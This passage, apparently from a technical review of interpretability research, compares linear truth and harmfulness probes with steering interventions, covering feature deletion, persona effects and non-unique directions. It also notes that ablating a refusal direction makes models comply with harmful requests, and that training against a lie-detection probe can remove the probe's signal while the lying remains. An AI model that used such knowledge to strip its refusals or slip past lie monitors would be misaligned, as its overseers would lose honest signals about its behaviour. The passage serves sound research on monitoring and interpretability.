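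This needn't contradict Sadeghi and Becker, because DynaSteer uses the Fisher direction in two ways. It steers along the direction, and it uses the Fisher score to set the steering strength, which is zero when the score is at or above the average for correct reasoning. The Fisher direction should be better than the mean difference for scoring. With mean-difference scores, correct reasoning was steered 39% as strongly as faulty reasoning, so the edits risked spoiling good answers. Setting the strength with the Fisher score while steering along the mean difference would show which use produced the gain.

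Sadeghi and Becker tried a combination of this kind on PopQA, pushing along the mean difference only when a probe flagged the question. They compared this with pushing on every question at a strength that lost as many correct answers. Abstention on the uncertain errors rose more with the probe in all three models: by 29 points against 25 in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

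### Which parts of a probe matter to the answer

A probe's direction may mix components that affect the answer with others that don't. Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate them in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer incorrectly, and took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, then gave

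$$h\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is one of 16,384 learned directions, called features, and $f_i$ is how active it is.

They ranked the features twice. One ranking used $|w\cdot d_i|$, the weight that an existing truth probe gives to each feature. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to $f_i$. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings, although chance would give about 2. Tiwari and colleagues then deleted sets of features from the hidden state by subtracting $f_i d_i$, and counted how often the answer flipped:

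| Features deleted | Answers flipped | Flipped, with separate data for ranking and testing |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% | 12.2% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% |

The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the flipped answers weren't gibberish. Deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's score about five times as much as deleting the shared features but flipped fewer answers, so a large effect on the probe does not guarantee a large effect on the model.

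But the contrast is weaker than it looks in the first column. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so deleting them should flip more answers. On separate data, deleting them flipped only modestly more answers than deleting probe-only features. The random features are also an easy comparison, since deleting them barely changed the next-token probabilities (KL divergence was near zero, against 0.11 for the shared set). When Tiwari and colleagues instead selected features by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on their activity as well as their weight, deletion flipped 17.6% of answers. So the probe's score does draw on features that matter to the answer, but the weights alone are a poor way to find them, much as we would expect from Haufe's argument.

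Across 800 statements, deleting shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not rise. Tiwari and colleagues take the consistency of these changes as a sign of causal control. The same pattern would occur if the features made the model more likely to answer "True" regardless of the statement.

### Removing truth from a persona

A language model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then deny it when playing Aristotle. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used linear truth probes to test whether role-play changes only the model's output or also what it represents as true.

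Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether the shift in truth-probe scores under a persona affects the model's answer. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labelled as true 41 to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500, compared with 3 to 6% without it, and the truth-probe scores for these statements shifted towards "true".

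If the persona changed the answers by changing what the model represents as true, removing the truth directions should cancel most of the effect, but it reduced the effect by 0 to 13%. A second truth probe, at the position where the model produces its answer, correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. Ghosh reports similar results for full-sentence replies.

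This is a clear gap between prediction and causation, but the null result is limited because the persona could still act through a nonlinear representation of truth or through directions that the probes missed. Ghosh is confident about the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and limits the claim to linear probes.

### Many directions detect the same thing

Predictive accuracy also can't identify a unique direction. If the training texts don't vary along some direction, a probe can give it any weight without changing how it ranks them. With 200 examples in 4,096 dimensions, there are thousands of such directions. The ridge penalty selects small weights for them, but this choice isn't evidence about which directions the model uses. The choice matters for steering because later layers may respond strongly to a component that had no effect on the ranking.

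Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to max-pooled hidden states and another to last-token hidden states to detect harmful requests. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each still detected harmful requests in hidden states pooled the other way, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. The directions are related, with a cosine of 0.29, compared with a typical value of about 0.03 for two random directions in a thousand dimensions. But removing the last-token direction left at least 89% of the length of the max-pooled mean difference and barely reduced detection performance with max pooling.

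Llorente-Saguer also removed the max-pooled mean difference and refitted the classifier. The average AUROC in the four instruction-following models fell to 0.598. Removing the mean difference makes the class means equal, which is enough to explain the drop, as in the hallucination study by Lee and colleagues. The drop therefore isn't evidence that the models represent harmfulness in a single direction.

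The angle between two probes' directions is a poor measure of whether the probes score texts similarly, because it counts directions in which hidden states hardly vary as much as those in which they vary greatly. Correlating the two probes' scores on the same new texts is more informative, but even a correlation near 1 wouldn't show that the two directions steer the model equally well.

Arditi and colleagues (2024) obtained their refusal direction using one of the two constructions, the last-token mean difference, and tested its effect on behaviour. Removing the direction made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They selected the direction by its effect on refusals, whereas Llorente-Saguer selected layers by AUROC. A high AUROC for the max-pooled direction doesn't show that removing or adding it would change behaviour in the same way.

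### Which claims need an intervention

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This score flags lies in a given kind of traffic | Reliable prediction on new examples of that traffic, at the threshold in use |
| Pushing along this direction makes the model refuse | Steering that beats random directions with the same side effect |
| The model needs this information in order to refuse | Removal, with a check that new classifiers can no longer read it |
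| This direction carries the difference between two replies | Swapping its value between runs, compared with swapping the whole hidden state |
| The model represents truth along exactly this direction | More than a high AUROC or successful steering, since several directions can have both |

A monitor only needs the Fisher direction to predict the model's behaviour. It can rely on a by-product of lying that doesn't influence the reply, as long as the by-product keeps appearing whenever the model lies. A developer can therefore use the direction for monitoring even if it works badly for steering.

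If the probe detects only a by-product of lying, training the model to lower the probe's score could remove the by-product but not the lying, which the probe would then no longer detect. Before training against a probe, the developer needs evidence that the lying depends on what the probe measures, and should keep a separate test of honesty that is not used in training.
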